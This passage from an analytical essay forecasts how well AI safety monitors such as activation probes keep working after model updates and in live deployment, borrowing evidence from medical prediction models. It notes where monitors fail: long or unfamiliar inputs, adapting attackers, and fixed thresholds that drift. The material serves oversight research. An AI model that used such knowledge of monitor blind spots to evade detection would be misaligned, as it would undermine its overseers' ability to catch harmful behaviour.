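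Shire and Kim, by contrast, found almost no change in ranking. One likely reason is that the two studies' probes read the model in different places. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, while Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt's tokens and used the layer that had worked best. *Represented but misread* (2026) supports this explanation. Its probes for the authorship of texts transferred between a base model and its post-trained version with little loss at positions within the text, but only partly at the position where the answer forms. Within the text, separation fell by an average of at most 0.15 standard deviations, which would lower an AUROC of 0.95 to about 0.94.

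Good ranking did not ensure that a threshold kept the same false positive rate after an update. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed and 1% of them exceed the threshold. If an update raises every harmless and dangerous score by one standard deviation, the AUROC stays the same but the false positive rate rises to 9%. Real updates mostly behaved this way. In 57 of 63 tests, changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores accounted for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5.

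Scores can also fall after a model is updated. After one update of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe's sensitivity dropped from 74% to 37%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. False alarms fell by about 95%, so a company that tracked only false alarms might have mistaken the change for an improvement.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a far worse result, in which a toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to chance level. But they simulated the update by adding noise to the model's internal representation of each text. They describe the noise as 2% of the representation's length, but if they added that much to each of the 896 coordinates, as their formula for random noise implies, the total noise was about 60% of the representation's length. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and the tests on real updates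 suggest that they do.

A company can repair most of the damage by retraining the probe. In a sample of Duan's tests, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels, running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a conversion from the new internal states to the old ones. It succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it, by the lenient standard of recovering half the lost AUROC or getting above 0.70. When Shire and Kim tried this kind of repair, the repaired probes still ranked examples well, but with one of the two conversion methods the false positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, so a repaired probe still needs a new threshold.

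### Reasons to expect a smaller gap

AI developers control their live data feed. A prompt reaches a filter complete, whereas the records at Michigan arrived late and were revised. Faults still occur. A token limit, for example, prevented OpenAI's o3 from scoring most attacks. In one of Shire and Kim's tests, a new version of a model added a chat template, the standard markers placed around each message. The probe then flagged safe prompts about ten times as often, though the model's weights had also changed. Because developers control the feed, they can fix such faults quickly once somebody notices them.

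Heavy traffic helps with false alarms but hardly at all with misses. A popular chatbot quickly receives enough harmless messages to set even a strict threshold. Stored harmless prompts can also show when an update has changed a threshold's false positive rate. Shire and Kim compared the average and spread of such prompts' scores before and after an update. This check caught 92% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and it cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught only 2% of the cases with such a change.

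Developers can retrain AI monitors quickly because they don't have to wait for patients' outcomes. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels. In one family of models, the probe on the smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best result on a test of true and false statements, and the probe on the largest needed 240. Results on smaller models predicted the AUROC of a probe on the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. An error of 0.02 in either direction still leaves a wide range of possible sensitivities, since AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.97 correspond to sensitivities of about 41% and 63% at a false positive rate of 1%. Fast retraining also doesn't give developers examples of attacks that nobody has found.

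Larger models may generalise better, but the evidence is mixed. Wu and Wei found that 1 − AUROC fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest in the same family. Their test examples came from the same process as their training examples, so this shows that larger models score better on held-out data, but not that the gap between retrospective and prospective performance shrinks. The Gemini tests give more direct evidence. With instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught most of the long attacks that defeated an ordinary attention probe, but the smaller Flash-Lite missed more than half of them.

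False alarms from AI monitors will probably be no harder to predict than those from medical monitors, and much easier to correct. Misses are likely to be more common than the medical average suggests when attackers adapt or use kinds of input the developers did not anticipate.

### A worked forecast

Suppose an activation probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out cases. If its scores are normally distributed, it catches 50% of dangerous cases at a false positive rate of 1%. Subtracting the average loss of 0.037 that Rockenschaub and colleagues found gives an AUROC of 0.913, and the probe would then catch 34% of dangerous cases at the same false positive rate.

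The spread is harder to borrow. van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.055 between settings, which would put the upper end of the range at 1.02, above the maximum possible AUROC. Their models averaged only 0.73. In the preprint of that work, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, justify their method by noting that the observed values stay well away from the limits. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem in their review of sepsis models by converting each AUROC to log odds:

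log odds = ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC))

On the log-odds scale, a standard deviation of 0.055 around 0.73 becomes 0.055 / (0.73 × 0.27), or about 0.28. The log odds corresponding to 0.913, plus or minus 1.96 × 0.28, convert back to a range of 0.86 to 0.95.

If the spread shrinks as the AUROC approaches 1, the average loss probably shrinks too. The median AUROC of the heart-disease models in the Tufts registry fell from 0.77 to 0.73, a loss of 0.21 in log odds. The same loss in log odds would lower the probe's AUROC only from 0.95 to 0.94.

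Duan's results offer a check on both the scale and the conversion to sensitivity. The table gives medians across all updates. The predicted loss of sensitivity assumes that scores are normally distributed. Both sensitivity columns are in percentage points, at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Probe for | AUROC before | AUROC loss | Loss in log odds | Predicted loss of sensitivity | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
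| Safe or unsafe look-alikes | 0.993 | 0.005 | 0.55 | 7 | 3 |
| High-stakes messages | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.61 | 13 | 12 |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 0.024 | 0.39 | 10 | 10 |
| Private information | 0.848 | 0.089 | 0.57 | 10 | 7 |

The losses in AUROC differ by a factor of 17, but in log odds they are all roughly 0.5, so log odds seem to be the better scale. The predicted losses of sensitivity are close to the measured ones for two probes and too high for the others. The measured losses are imprecise because most tests had about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false positive rate amounts to only one or two false positives.

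A loss of 0.5 would take the probe from 0.95 to 0.92, which allows a comparison between forecasts from medicine and one from AI.

| Basis of the forecast | AUROC | Sensitivity at FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | 0.95 | 50% |
| Intensive care, loss of 0.037 | 0.91 (0.86–0.95) | 34% (21–49%) |
| Heart disease, loss rescaled | 0.94 (0.90–0.96) | 44% (30–58%) |
| Duan's model updates | 0.92 | 37% |

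The AI figure falls between the two medical ones. A reasonable forecast is therefore that the probe will catch about 40% of dangerous cases, but anything from 20% to 60% would be unsurprising. It depends on several borrowed assumptions:

- The intensive-care loss comes from stored records at new hospitals, and part of it reflects inflated internal scores. A developer with an honest held-out test might lose less.
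- The spread comes from heart-disease models, most of them simple formulas. Nobody has measured it for one AI monitor across many products.
- The conversion to sensitivity assumes normal scores with the same standard deviation for harmless and dangerous cases.
- Someone resets the threshold to keep false positives at 1%. In Shire and Kim's worst case nobody did, and sensitivity rose from 40% to 79% at the cost of about 15 times as many false alarms.
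- Attackers don't adapt, and live inputs are of the same kinds as the training data. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks is far outside the forecast range.

### Predictions that could fail

One testable prediction from the comparison with medicine is that developers will forecast false alarm rates more accurately than miss rates. When Anthropic set the thresholds of two filters using stored conversations, the live refusal rates differed from the target by factors of 1.4 and 2.6, but the jailbreak detector's miss rate rose by a factor of 27 in nine months. The prediction assumes that the developer runs the finished monitor on recent traffic, since a threshold carried over from an older model can be wrong by a factor of 15. The prediction would be wrong if companies estimated misses by reading samples of unflagged messages and found that their miss forecasts were typically off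 by a smaller factor than their false alarm forecasts.

A fixed threshold should also become unreliable before the monitor's ranking of cases gets much worse. Van Calster and colleagues describe this pattern in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. For AI monitors, the prediction is that the false positive rate at a fixed threshold will usually double or halve before the AUROC has fallen by 0.05. Shire and Kim's results fit this, but Duan's large losses of AUROC may not. Duan did not report false positive rates at the old thresholds. If those rates mostly stayed within a factor of two while the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, that would count against the prediction.

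A less certain prediction is that the variation in performance between deployments will exceed the average loss. One good test is weak evidence, as medical models show. CRUSADE, a model for patients with angina, had an AUROC of 0.82 in its first external test, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.87. After nine tests, van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated its average at 0.69 and the range for the next hospital at 0.50 to 0.89. In log odds, the spread of 0.28 between settings is larger than the average loss of 0.21 in the Tufts registry but smaller than the loss of about 0.5 in Duan's tests, so the prediction could easily fail for probes that nobody retrains. A company could test it by running one monitor in ten or more products and comparing the standard deviation of the AUROCs, after removing chance variation, with the average loss.

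Monitors should lose the most performance on types of input that were absent from training, as with the long prompts in the Gemini tests and the short multilingual texts in the PAN competition. The main reason to doubt this prediction is that model updates can also greatly reduce performance on familiar inputs. The Mistral probe lost half its sensitivity on the same prompts, and Duan's probe for private information fell below an AUROC of 0.70 in 28% of tests. The prediction would be wrong if a review of live misses found that most of the worst losses were on familiar kinds of request. Reviewers would have to list the familiar kinds before looking at the results, since almost any failure can be described afterwards as a new kind of input.
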